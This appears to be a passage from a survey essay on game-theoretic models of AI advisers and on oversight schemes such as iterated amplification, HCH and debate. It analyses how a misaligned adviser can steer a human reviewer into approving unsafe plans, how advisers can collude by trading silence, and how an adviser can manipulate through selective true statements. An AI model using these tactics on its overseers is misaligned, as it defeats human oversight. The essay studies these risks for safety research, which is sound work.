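Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a judge who has just heard "guilty" would gain from even a little more evidence, but an adviser that expects this evidence can adjust its recommendations to cancel the gain. Suppose the reviewer has a test that catches 10% of unsafe plans and never flags a safe one. Against the 7/9 rule, under which the adviser recommends approval for 78% of unsafe plans, the test raises her payoff from 0 to 0.07 per plan. If the adviser takes the test into account, it recommends approval for about 86% of unsafe plans, and her payoff returns to 0.

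A better remedy is for her to make a commitment too. Kamenica and Gentzkow note in a footnote that if both sides can commit, the human can threaten to take the adviser's least favourite act whenever she is left in any doubt. A reviewer who will reject every plan she isn't certain about forces the adviser to reveal everything, and she gets 0.7. But she must keep her commitment even when a plan turns out to be 95% likely to be safe and approving it would be worth 0.8 to her. As with the randomised choices that keep forecasters honest, she gets useful advice by giving up some of her freedom to act on it.

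The model also assumes that she and the adviser start from the same prior, and even a small difference can cause her to lose. Suppose she believes that 74% of plans are safe when the true figure is 70%. Alone, she still rejects everything and gets 0, so her mistake does no harm. But she now needs less convincing, and an adviser with this information can recommend approval for about 95% of unsafe plans. She expects to break even but loses 0.15 per plan. An error in the other direction helps her. If she thinks that only 60% of plans are safe, the adviser can get her to approve no more than half of the unsafe ones, and she gains 0.25 per plan. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuasion between people who start from different beliefs.

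Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the cause. But the reviewer who is four points too optimistic reasons correctly from a slightly wrong number. Her error weakens the freedom-to-ignore argument more than carelessness would, because she cannot tell that she should have ignored the advice.

### How much one misaligned adviser can be worth

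The approval-seeking adviser is no help to a human who judges one plan at a time. If she faces many related questions at once, the adviser may have to reveal something useful to persuade her. Yachbes and Tardos (2026) work out how much in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*.

In their model the human guesses $n$ bits, each of which is 0 or 1, and scores a point for every correct guess. The adviser sees all the bits and scores a point for every bit that she guesses as 1, whether or not it is 1. Write $R_0$ for her expected score without advice, and $R_{\max}$ for the best expected score she can get from an adviser that uses a rule which is optimal for itself. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

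$$R_{\max}\le\frac{n+R_0}{2}.$$

A perfect score is $n$, so the adviser closes at most half of the gap between the human's unaided score $R_0$ and $n$. The human can always score at least $n/2$ by guessing the likelier value of each bit, so $R_{\max}$ is at most $\frac{3}{2}R_0$.

The proof starts from the conflict between their scores. If a bit is really 0, exactly one of them scores a point: she does if she guesses 0, and the adviser does if she guesses 1. If the bit is really 1, they can score at most two points between them. Let $P$ be the expected number of bits that are 1, and let $R$ and $S$ be her expected score and the adviser's. Adding up over all the bits gives

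$$R+S\le n+P,$$

so a high score for the adviser puts a ceiling on hers.

Yachbes and Tardos then show that the adviser can always score fairly well, using a rule that is simple to describe. The adviser draws a second, fictitious string of bits from the prior and announces the real string and the fictitious one without revealing which is which. She now thinks the two equally likely. Wherever either string has a 1, guessing 1 is at least as good as guessing 0, so she guesses 1. A bit with probability $p$ of being 1 gets this guess with probability $2p-p^2=p+p(1-p)$. The extra term $p(1-p)$ is at least half of $\min(p,1-p)$, which is her chance of getting that bit wrong unaided. Over all the bits her expected number of unaided mistakes is $n-R_0$, so the adviser's best rule must give it

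$$S\ge P+\tfrac12(n-R_0).$$

Putting this into the earlier inequality leaves $R\le n-\tfrac12(n-R_0)$, which is the bound.

If the bits are independent, she gains nothing, because the adviser can treat each bit as a separate persuasion problem and hold her to her unaided score on each. If they are weakly dependent, in the sense that every string is at least $1-\eta$ times as likely as it would be with independent bits, her gain is at most $\eta n$. With 100 bits and $\eta=0.05$, that is at most five more correct guesses.

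She can gain more when the bits are strongly dependent, as Yachbes and Tardos show with a case of six correlated bits. She scores 3.1 unaided. When the adviser uses the rule that is best for it, it scores 5 out of 6 and she scores 3.9, which is 39/31, or about 1.26, times her unaided score. A fifth of the time, the adviser sends a message that leaves only two possible strings. Both strings have the same first four bits, so she learns those for certain, including two 0s that the adviser wants her to guess as 1. The adviser accepts this because the same message gets her to guess 1 on the two bits that are still uncertain. The largest possible ratio is between 39/31 and 3/2, and they leave its exact value as an open problem.

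### An adviser that cannot commit

An AI adviser whose rule can change from one conversation to the next doesn't fit the persuasion model. Economists call its messages *cheap talk* because it can send any message without penalty, whatever it knows. In the approval example, such an adviser would recommend every plan. The human would learn nothing, reject everything and get 0, and the adviser would get no approvals. The adviser's 93.3% approval rate therefore depends on its ability to commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would get it a higher rate.

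Cheap talk can still be useful if the human chooses from a range of options and the adviser's bias is small. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, prove that in equilibrium the adviser in effect divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth is in. Under some further assumptions, the human does better as their preferences become more similar. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that these equilibria exist and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands.)

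Suppose the reviewer has to choose how much testing a plan needs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and her loss is the square of her error. The adviser always prefers 0.1 more than the right amount. If she took exact figures at face value, it would add 0.1 to each, and if she corrected for that, it would add more. However, the adviser can still credibly send one of two coarse messages, "low" for amounts below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. She responds to these with 0.15 and 0.65. When the right amount is exactly 0.3, the adviser prefers 0.4, which is halfway between her two responses, so it gains nothing by sending "high" for amounts below 0.3 or "low" for amounts above it. Her expected squared error falls from 0.083 without advice to 0.031 with it. If the adviser's bias is 0.25 or more, it can't credibly convey any information.

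If the same adviser could commit to a rule, it would reveal the exact amount every time. Under a fixed rule, its expected loss is her expected squared error plus a constant 0.01, so reducing her error reduces its own loss by the same amount. Whether commitment helps the human therefore depends on the kind of bias. It helps both of them in the testing case but only the adviser in the approval case.

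### Several advisers with different goals

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a human could do as well with several misaligned advisers as with one that shared her goals. In their setup, each developer commits to a rule for how its model converses. This reasonably describes a company that trains a model at great expense and then deploys it with fixed weights. The human observes the rules, questions the models as she sees fit, and acts.

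The advisers' goals must satisfy one condition. Let $u(a,y)$ be the human's payoff from act $a$ when the state of the world is $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be adviser $i$'s payoff. There must be non-negative weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, and a constant $c$, such that

$$\sup_{a,y}\Big|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

In words, some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs must match the human's, up to a constant, to within $\varepsilon$ for every act and state. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the advisers' payoffs, so her payoff must lie in or near it, up to a constant. No single adviser's payoff has to be close to hers, and nobody has to know the weights.

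Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who consults several medical models, each sponsored by a drug company. Every model prefers better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Each drug has one manufacturer, so every prescription gives exactly one model its commercial bonus. The average bonus across the models is therefore the same for every drug, and their average preference among drugs depends only on the patient's benefit.

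The reviewer can have two such advisers. Both share her payoffs, but the approval-seeking adviser gets an extra 4 whenever she approves, and the rejection-seeking adviser gets an extra 4 whenever she rejects. This bonus makes each adviser prefer the verdict it seeks for every plan, safe or unsafe. Their payoffs always average to hers plus 2, so the condition holds with equal weights and $\varepsilon=0$.

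| What the reviewer learns | Plans she approves | Her payoff | Approval-seeking adviser's payoff | Rejection-seeking adviser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Only what the 7/9 rule reveals | 93.3% | 0 | 3.73 | 0.27 |
| Which plans are safe | 70% | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

If the approval-seeking adviser uses the 7/9 rule, the rejection-seeking adviser can defeat it by revealing that a few of the recommended plans are certainly safe. The remaining recommended plans are then slightly less than 75% likely to be safe, so the human rejects them all. The approval-seeking adviser gets almost nothing, and would do better to reveal everything and get 3.5. As long as either adviser hides something, the other can gain by exploiting it. If both reveal everything, neither can gain by changing its rule alone, because the other has already told the human the truth.

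In every equilibrium, the human's payoff is at least 0.7, which is what an honest, fully informed adviser would have given her. Either adviser could reveal everything on its own, which would give the approval-seeking adviser 3.5 and the rejection-seeking adviser 1.9. Each must get at least that much in equilibrium, so together they get at least 5.4. Their payoffs always add up to twice hers plus 4, so hers is at least (5.4 − 4)/2 = 0.7.

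The condition requires the advisers to share her concerns a little. If they cared only about the verdict, no average of their payoffs would depend on whether a plan was safe. She would still learn the truth in this yes-or-no choice, since each adviser could exploit whatever the other hid. But choices with more possible states are harder. As Collina and colleagues note, Ravindran and Cui proved that advisers with directly opposed interests reveal everything, under a technical condition that can hold only if the human has a different best action for every state.

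### Three versions of the guarantee

The simplest theorem in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* assumes that the human responds optimally. If a single adviser that shared her goals could get her to learn her best act, then in every equilibrium with the misaligned advisers she does within $2\varepsilon$ of how she would have done with that adviser. The proof is the calculation above with general weights, and the factor of 2 arises because the mismatch $\varepsilon$ enters it twice.

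Optimal response makes the human easy to manipulate near a threshold. A tiny change in belief at 75% flips the reviewer from rejecting to approving, and the 7/9 rule exploits this. It also makes the theorem fragile, because an aligned adviser that brought her only approximately to the right belief might leave her on the wrong side of the threshold. Another theorem therefore assumes *quantal response*, a model from behavioural economics in which she chooses each act with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\times\text{expected payoff}}$. She is more likely to choose better acts, and a small change in belief changes her behaviour only slightly. She loses at most $\log(\text{number of acts})/\lambda$ in expected payoff compared with always taking the act that looks best. The theorem also assumes that she honestly reports her estimates in every round of conversation. The guarantee then needs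 only that an aligned adviser could bring her estimates close to the truth.

Collina and colleagues show that this is possible when her information and the advisers' are substitutes, meaning roughly that knowing one makes the other less useful. But the conversation may have to be extremely long. For a choice between two actions, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, their formulas give a worst case of about $10^{14}$ rounds to get every estimate within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability. Real conversations might settle much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

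In a further theorem, the human picks one adviser. She works out how well she would do on average with each, then deals only with the best, as a hospital might sign a contract with one provider after a trial period. In equilibrium she again gets within $2\varepsilon$ of what an aligned adviser would have given her, but without assumptions about how information is distributed. If she were getting less, any adviser could win the contract by behaving as an aligned one would, and the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs would rise, so at least one adviser would gain by doing so. This result is the most practical of the three for an organisation choosing a supplier. It relies heavily on the trial, because an adviser that behaved well while she evaluated it and differently afterwards would not have committed to a rule.

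### Experiments on the convex-hull condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of misaligned models come closer to a target than the individual models do. They asked GPT-4.1 mini to rate 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset while playing an ordinary person with common sense, and treated its ratings as the human's payoffs. The advisers were 100 rewordings of the same instruction. The best weighted average of the advisers' ratings had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's. On film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, where the target was the average rating by real viewers, the reduction was about 71%, or 75% if the weights didn't have to sum to 1.

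The plain average did badly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single adviser. The results were similar when the advisers started from six different moral outlooks or tastes in films. Collina and colleagues compared survey answers from real Americans with the opinions of nine language models. The best non-negative combination of models consistently matched individual respondents better than any single model did.

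These results support the claim that a mixture can be much closer to a person than any of its parts. They are weaker evidence for the theorems' condition, because it limits the largest mismatch over acts and states, while the experiments measured average error. Collina and colleagues point out that one of their proofs needs this limit to hold only for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or with an aligned adviser. In the ETHICS experiment, the "human" was also a language model, and the advisers were the same model with its instruction reworded.

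A separate set of simulations computed the equilibria of small games in which the human picks one of up to six advisers. The human's payoff always met the theoretical bound and usually exceeded it, and in most cases adding a second adviser improved it considerably. The advisers were represented by tables of payoffs, and nobody has yet used this method to show that language models talking to a person would end up being honest.

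### Shared biases and collusion

Collina and colleagues give a reason to expect the condition to hold even without rival sponsors. If every developer tries to match the human's goals and the errors are random and independent, the average of enough advisers' goals will be close to the human's. By their formula, a decision with two acts and two states requires 254 advisers to get the mismatch down to 0.1 with 95% probability, and the guarantee still allows a loss of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They name six companies as examples of providers, and these companies train on similar data with similar methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

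If every adviser has the same bias, so does every mixture of them. In the doctor's case, the sponsors' preferences for their own drugs cancel out, but all the sponsors may favour prescribing something over waiting. Two approval-seeking advisers are no better for the reviewer than one. In one equilibrium, the first uses the 7/9 rule, the other stays silent, and the reviewer gets 0. The mismatch $\varepsilon$ is now 2, so the theorem guarantees her only $0.7-4=-3.3$, far less than she could get by ignoring both. Adding a hundred more advisers of the same kind would not change this. For AI systems, this is probably the most serious weakness of the approach, because the biases that worry people most, such as a tendency to seek approval from raters, come from training methods that developers share.

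Advisers can also collude, even when the condition holds exactly, because an equilibrium rules out only changes that one adviser could profitably make alone. In the example with two opposed advisers, their payoffs add up to twice the reviewer's plus 4, so any deal that raises their total also helps her. But suppose the approval-seeking adviser's bonus is 20 instead of 4. The condition still holds, with weights of 1/6 and 5/6, and competition still gives the reviewer 0.7. If the rejection-seeking adviser agrees to stay silent while the other uses the 7/9 rule, it loses about 1.6 and the approval-seeking adviser gains almost 4. With a side payment of 2 to the rejection-seeking adviser, this deal leaves both advisers better off and puts the reviewer back at 0. AI systems that advise on thousands of decisions wouldn't need money, since they could trade silence on one decision for silence on another.

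Yachbes and Tardos cite work by Gentzkow and Kamenica that identifies conditions under which competing advisers reveal at least as much as colluding ones would. This result is a reason to protect competition between advisers, but it doesn't give the human a way to detect collusion.

### Advisers that ignore each other, and rules that nobody can see

Consulting several advisers is not enough by itself. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence attorney, each of whom behaves as if the other didn't exist. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge receives a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor always prefers conviction and the defence attorney always prefers acquittal, but both care somewhat about the truth, and their payoffs add up to the judge's.

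The judge would convict on the prior alone, so the prosecutor tells her nothing. The defence attorney designs evidence that points to innocence for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. When the evidence points to innocence, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and the judge acquits in a tie. With both advisers she averages 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everyone without hearing either of them, against 2 if she knew the truth. The advisers' goals balance perfectly, but she gains nothing because neither has adjusted to what the other would reveal.

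It is hard to predict whether AI developers would adjust in this way. Yachbes and Tardos note a proof by Hossain and colleagues that even finding one adviser's best response to the others is computationally intractable in general, as is finding an equilibrium. Companies do respond to each other's products, but that falls far short of computing the best rule for every possible conversation.

The human also has to know the rules her advisers follow. Collina and colleagues suggest that she learns them indirectly, from which product she is using and how it has answered her and other people in the past. A reviewer who is sure that 70% of plans are safe could work out from a 93% recommendation rate that her adviser isn't simply reporting the truth. If she doesn't know what share of plans are safe, she can't infer this from the rate. Records of past approvals help only if she can find out in time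 which plans were unsafe, and scalable oversight is mostly about cases where she can't.

Finally, Collina and colleagues acknowledge that commitment may describe AI systems less well as they keep more memory and change over time, and that models of cheap talk may then fit better. This would matter for the reviewer with two opposed advisers. Without commitment, and with no way for her to check their claims, the approval-seeking adviser can say about an unsafe plan whatever it would have said about a safe one, and the rejection-seeking adviser can do the same in reverse. The advisers' competition is therefore the same in both cases, and she approves safe and unsafe plans equally often. Her best response is to reject everything, which gives her 0, the same as she would get without advisers, even though both advisers know the answer.

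## Amplification: a human who answers questions with the help of AI assistants

The advisers in these economic models have their own goals, and the human has to use their advice as well as possible. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed building advisers from human judgement instead. In his method, *iterated amplification*, developers would train an adviser to answer as a human with good help would. They would then give the human copies of this adviser to help with harder questions, and train the next adviser on the resulting answers. The method is partly based on an idea about how an AI should choose what to do.

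### Approval-directed agents

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes a human called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rates actions, so he never has to write down a goal for Arthur to pursue by whatever means it finds. The drawback is that Arthur does something only if it looks good to both of them, so in chess it would pass over a brilliant move that Hugh would think was a blunder.

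Hugh doesn't normally rate anything, because Arthur acts on a prediction of his ratings. The imagined Hugh can therefore spend hours on each of a billion small decisions. He might also have a team of assistants, or an earlier version of Arthur might advise him while he rates its more capable successor.

How Hugh rates actions affects which one Arthur chooses. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing but believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for staying put and 0 for a collapse, Arthur stays put.

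Here, Arthur predicts whether Hugh would say no instead of asking him. Christiano suggests that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even when its prediction is correct, so that it also asks when its prediction is wrong.

Christiano expects this kind of agent to fail gently. In a related essay on Arbital, he argues that even a vague model of people is enough to predict that they won't approve of being killed. An AI with a roughly correct model would ask questions and avoid manipulating anyone, which would give people time to correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an AI might instead conclude that Hugh approves of whatever maximises expected utility, get the utility slightly wrong, and kill him because the rule recommends it. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction about Hugh, and that the question is how hard it is for an AI to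 notice that. Ryan Carey accepted his point for the kinds of actions people ordinarily take, but not for an AI that searches all possible actions for the one with the highest predicted rating. Carey's distinction matters for amplification, which in its most cautious form uses imitation and avoids such a search.

### Amplification and distillation

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, starts with a trade-off. An AI that imitates people behaves much as they do, but its ability also stays close to theirs. An AI rewarded for results may become far more capable, but it may also exploit any flaw in how its developers measure those results. Christiano wanted to exceed human ability using only imitation or similarly narrow training.

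1. A human, H, trains a first assistant, A[0], to do tasks as she would do them.
2. She takes on a harder task with many copies of A[0], splitting it into parts and combining their answers. Cotra calls this whole arrangement Amplify(H, A[0]).
3. Developers train a new model, A[1], to give quickly the answers that Amplify(H, A[0]) reached slowly. This step is *distillation*.
4. H then works with copies of A[1], and developers train A[2] on the results. In general,

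$$A[n+1]=\text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H,A[n])).$$

Amplification is modeled on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself. Its neural network suggested moves, a slow search used those suggestions to find better ones, and further training taught the network to predict what the search would choose. In Christiano's scheme, a human directing AI assistants replaces the search.

Suppose H has to decide whether a waterworks should install new control software. She gives one sub-question to each of three copies of A[0]:

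- What does the software control? (The chlorine dosing.)
- What happened at other waterworks that installed it? (Two of eleven had faults, the longer of which lasted six hours.)
- How long can the staff control the dosing by hand? (Four hours.)

H notices that six is more than four and answers "not until the staff can cover a six-hour fault". None of the assistants could have given this answer, because each had seen only one part of the problem. After training on many such cases, A[1] can answer the original question equally well by itself. In the next round, H might plan the modernisation of forty waterworks and give the whole earlier question to one copy of A[1].

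The amount of human thought behind each answer grows quickly. One reader of Cotra's summary calculated that if A[0] is useless and H has two assistants in every round, A[1] imitates one person, A[2] imitates three, and A[n] imitates a group of $2^n-1$ people.

### Humans consulting HCH

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes what this process would approach if it could go on forever and distillation were perfect. In it, Hugh can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano offered it as the best precise definition he knew of a person's enlightened judgement, though he admitted it had plenty of problems.

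The process ends only if each Hugh answers what he can and passes on a smaller question. If every Hugh passed his question on unchanged, nobody would do any work. To prove a theorem, for example, the first Hugh might name three lemmas that would be enough to prove it, three more Hughs would look for ways to prove those, and the proofs would come back up the tree.

Nobody knows how much such a tree could do. A reader asked Christiano about one with ten levels, in which everyone has a day to think and can ask ten questions, for a total of about 1.1 billion person-days of work. Christiano guessed that this tree could get roughly from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity, though he said that most people were less optimistic. The reader pointed out that nobody in the tree could become fluent in calculus in a day.

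The same reader pointed out that HCH's definition refers to itself, so more than one pattern of answers may satisfy it. In one such pattern, the machine gives an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, so no Hugh in this tree ignores the advice, although each is free to. Christiano agreed that if a bad solution exists, designers have to work to rule it out, and said he wouldn't count on a method to find the good one otherwise.

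He also described versions that someone could build. In one, an algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting it. In another, an algorithm learns by reinforcement to produce whatever an advised human will rate most highly. He thought the second could probably match the full ability of the underlying algorithm and the first probably couldn't. But the second seeks high ratings, which worried Carey. The reader who calculated the size of the imitated group considered amplification safe when the new model imitates the advised human and unsafe when it pursues her rewards. If he and that reader are both right, the version that imitates is safer but less capable.

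### Who can ignore the advice

The freedom-to-ignore argument works as its defenders say in the first round. Cotra's pseudocode starts with a randomly initialised model, and one reader asked how that could help H. Another answered that H can ignore it and do the task herself. In that case Amplify(H, A) is the same as H, and the first trained model learns from her unaided work.

Ignoring the assistants does more harm in later rounds. By round five, H is working on questions that she could not answer alone. She may still refuse all help, but the next model would then learn from her unaided answers and lose the gains from earlier rounds.

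In practice, she therefore chooses which answers to reject, often with little information to judge them by. She asked the third assistant at the waterworks because she didn't know the answer, so if the assistant had said eight hours instead of four, she would have approved the software.

Mistakes that H misses also pass into the next generation of assistants. Suppose every question splits into ten parts, one uncorrected error makes the whole answer wrong, and H makes no mistakes of her own. If the assistants are wrong 0.1% of the time and she corrects 80% of their errors, the next model will be wrong about $10\times0.2\times0.1\%=0.2\%$ of the time. The error rate doubles each round and exceeds 3% after five. If she corrects 95% of errors, it halves each round. To keep the error rate from growing, she has to correct at least 90% of errors, even as the questions get harder.

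Once deployed, the final model imitates a human who weighed advice, but no human weighs advice on the question it is answering. The user can disregard its answer, as Karnofsky's user can close the map, but distillation has removed the intermediate questions and answers that might have helped her decide whether to. H's freedom to ignore advice protects the user only to the extent that H used that freedom well during training and the model learned to reject what H would have rejected.

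### Does each step preserve safety?

The case for the scheme resembles a proof by induction. A[0] behaves like H, who means well. A well-meaning human directing well-meaning assistants is a safe system, and a model that faithfully imitates a safe system is safe too. Cotra lists conditions that she considers probably necessary but not sufficient. Distillation and amplification must each reliably preserve alignment, and at least some people must be able to keep extending their abilities by delegating.

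Stuart Armstrong argued in 2018 that "preserving alignment" is the wrong goal, because an AI is aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. A spam filter, for example, is harmless as long as it can't influence who sends what. Even if A[n+1] is safe on everything that A[n] did, developers will give it larger tasks and more options, which the inductive step doesn't cover.

He compared H to a king whose ministers see everything for him. At a late stage she can't read the evidence herself, so copies of A[n] summarise it and predict the effects of each policy. They can lead her to almost any decision without lying, by choosing what to include. A bias shared by all the copies would have the same effect, even if they didn't conspire. The same problem arises with Collina and colleagues' competing advisers when they all have the same bias, but in amplification the advisers are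 identical by design.

Armstrong also described how manipulation could arise without anyone intending it. Suppose H runs several copies with different starting points and stops as soon as one produces a plan she likes. Distillation then favours models that quickly produce such plans. After a few more rounds, the assistants may be very good at persuading her, and she would be using those same assistants to discover this. H might also introduce manipulation herself if she distrusts the people who will direct the more powerful versions. She might use her assistants to influence those people, and the next model would learn to do the same.

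Wei Dai, another critic of the scheme, pointed out that Armstrong had left out *corrigibility*, which is central to Christiano's plan. A corrigible assistant tries to help its user and keep her in control, and lets her correct it. It doesn't need a complete account of her values, so Christiano hopes that small errors in training will do less damage.

*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) replied with the example of a valet to an ageing billionaire. The billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity, has only vague ideas of what makes one good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could steer him towards low administrative costs, animal welfare or local causes, and any of these would fit his original ideas. Armstrong concludes that forbidding threats and lies doesn't protect the billionaire if a pleasant hour of conversation can lead him to any view, and that the valet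 can't stay neutral without first working out what the billionaire really values.

In his reply to Armstrong, Christiano focused on what the assistant is trying to do rather than where the conversation leads. If he asks it what it hopes to achieve and it answers "to get you to believe X", he can tell it to stop. If it conceals its aim, he can ask related questions and look for inconsistencies, and it will have to tell increasingly elaborate lies to avoid being caught. He thinks that repeated questioning would separate corrigible assistants from those that are actively deceiving him, with little in between. Armstrong thought this was a better account of corrigibility than any he had seen, but doubted that it would expose an assistant that misleads with true statements, as the valet could by saying that he was helping the billionaire write his will.

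Wei Dai's example is harder to answer. In it, an assistant honestly believes that its user should change one of her values, tells her so, and offers to go through the arguments on both sides. Its grasp of moral philosophy is slightly skewed, but it is very good at explaining things. She can question it for as long as she likes, get honest answers, and still end up convinced of something false. A corrigible assistant will then help her act on her new belief, because Christiano wants it to follow the user as she is now. Christiano accepted that this can happen. He said he was aiming for an AI that tries to help in the way people want to be helped, and he regarded moral error and drifting values as separate, lower-priority problems.

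Christiano's test doesn't answer all of Armstrong's criticism. It addresses deliberate deception, but the freedom to ignore advice also fails when sincere advice is wrong and persuasive, and the test detects nothing in that case. Elsewhere, Christiano granted that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned, and that his inductive argument isn't trivial.

### Showing each human less

One way to protect H from persuasion is to limit what she reads. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes two versions of the scheme that readers often confuse. With *high-bandwidth oversight*, H has between fifteen minutes and a day and can read as much as time allows. With *low-bandwidth oversight*, she can receive only messages from a fixed, finite set, but she can pass longer material to other copies without looking at it.

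This addresses the danger of an input that corrupts its reader, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. One corrupted copy could spread the corruption to the rest, and a larger tree gives corruption more chances to start. Christiano speculated that a set of $10^8$ possible messages would probably be safe and one of $10^{30}$ probably wouldn't. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, $10^8$ messages allow two arbitrary words each, and $10^{30}$ allow about seven. At one second per message, a person could read all $10^8$ in a little over three years, so developers could hope to check in advance how that person responds to every one.

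If they can do that, they could also replace her with a table listing her response to each message. Saunders uses this to show how limiting the restriction is. Anyone who doubts that a large collection of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could. A translator draws on knowledge of the whole passage that she can't put into words, and she can't use that knowledge if she sees only two words at a time. Christiano concedes that such a system would translate worse than a person, but suggests that it could learn to use human translators' work safely.

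Somebody also has to work out how to split up the tasks, and a split that looks reasonable can be unsafe. Saunders gives the example of dividing "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to those values?" The answer to the first question will be only approximately right, and the action is then optimised for that approximation without leaving the user room to correct it.

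In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He awarded $3,000 to Eric Langlois for an argument that limiting each human's input may not protect the system as a whole. Langlois compared it to an attack on ordinary software in which the attacker adds no code but strings together harmless fragments of the program's own code. An input could similarly combine many humans' innocent steps into a computation that none of them would have agreed to. Saunders added that people who see so little will find this harder to notice. Short messages make advice less likely to impair H's judgement, but they also remove much of the information she would need to recognise bad advice.

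### Experiments on factored cognition

Both versions depend on *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that many workers can solve a hard problem together when each makes a small contribution and sees only part of the task. To illustrate the difficulty, Saunders asks whether a group could solve a textbook maths problem if nobody in it knew the subject and each member had fifteen minutes with the book.

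In the late 2010s, Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran experiments with human participants to test whether amplification preserves alignment and whether people can extend their abilities through delegation. It later moved to *factored evaluation*, in which people split up the work of judging an answer instead of producing one. With this method, the new model learns by reinforcement to score well with the evaluators, whereas in the original scheme it learned to imitate the answers.

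OpenAI's first amplification experiments used an algorithm instead of a human to supply the training signal, because a human would have added complications. The algorithm couldn't get tired or be persuaded by its assistants. Success in that setting shows that a model can learn from decomposed problems, but it is no evidence that a human will reject the assistants' wrong answers.

### Byrnes's reassessment

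Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI that works like the human brain safe, wrote in 2026 that he thinks amplification would never produce AI powerful enough to matter much, but that he wants to keep the idea of approval-directed agents. He builds on a distinction that Abram Demski drew in 2018. An AI that maximises its future ratings gains by brainwashing Hugh into giving high ones. If Hugh as he is now instead rates each plan before the AI acts, he gives the plan to brainwash him a low rating.

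The AI would have to consider far more plans than a real person could rate, perhaps trillions, so it needs a learned substitute for Hugh, which may mispredict his ratings. The substitute is also limited by Hugh's knowledge, and if the AI is inventing a new technology, Hugh won't understand the plans well enough to judge them.

Byrnes finds something similar in human pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and so takes pride in being honest. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking he is honest, but as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh disapproving of it. Byrnes thinks this shows that a generally intelligent mind can work this way, but he offers no design for an AI that would.

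A critic replied that imagined approval has no feedback to correct it when it departs from what is good. The critic also suspected that limited intelligence may be part of why some people behave well, and that someone would soon remove that limit from an AI. In fields such as philosophy, where others can't easily judge the work, people seem to seek the approval of their living colleagues. Byrnes answered that he didn't need most people to be like Alex. Some people stick to their principles even when they expect those they care about most to despise them for it, and he wants to know how their brains do it.

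His version removes both the human adviser and the human judge. The AI's internal model of Hugh rejects bad plans, so the protection depends on how accurate that model is, and the real Hugh may never hear of the plans it accepts.

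## Debate: a human who judges between two opposing AI systems

In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and the one she picks as the winner gets the reward, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In amplification, no assistant gains anything by exposing an error, and an error that the human misses passes into the next generation of assistants. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They came upon the idea while trying to understand amplification.

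The two debaters, Alice and Bob, each answer a question. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so they can't both benefit by colluding over the verdict. Developers can use two copies of one model to keep the debaters equally strong.

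The debaters are trained on the judge's verdicts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as a scheme for safely receiving advice from very capable AI, but after training, a user can ask a question and get an answer without any debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The debate follows a single line of argument through a tree of possible arguments that is far too large to show anyone. They compare this to Go, where a beginner can guess which of two professionals is stronger by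 watching one game and checking the final score.

Debate depends on the central claim in "AI safety via debate" (Irving et al., 2018) that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, Irving et al. hope that each debater will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. They say that only experiments can settle whether the claim holds for a given kind of question and judge.

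### What the PSPACE theorem assumes about the judge

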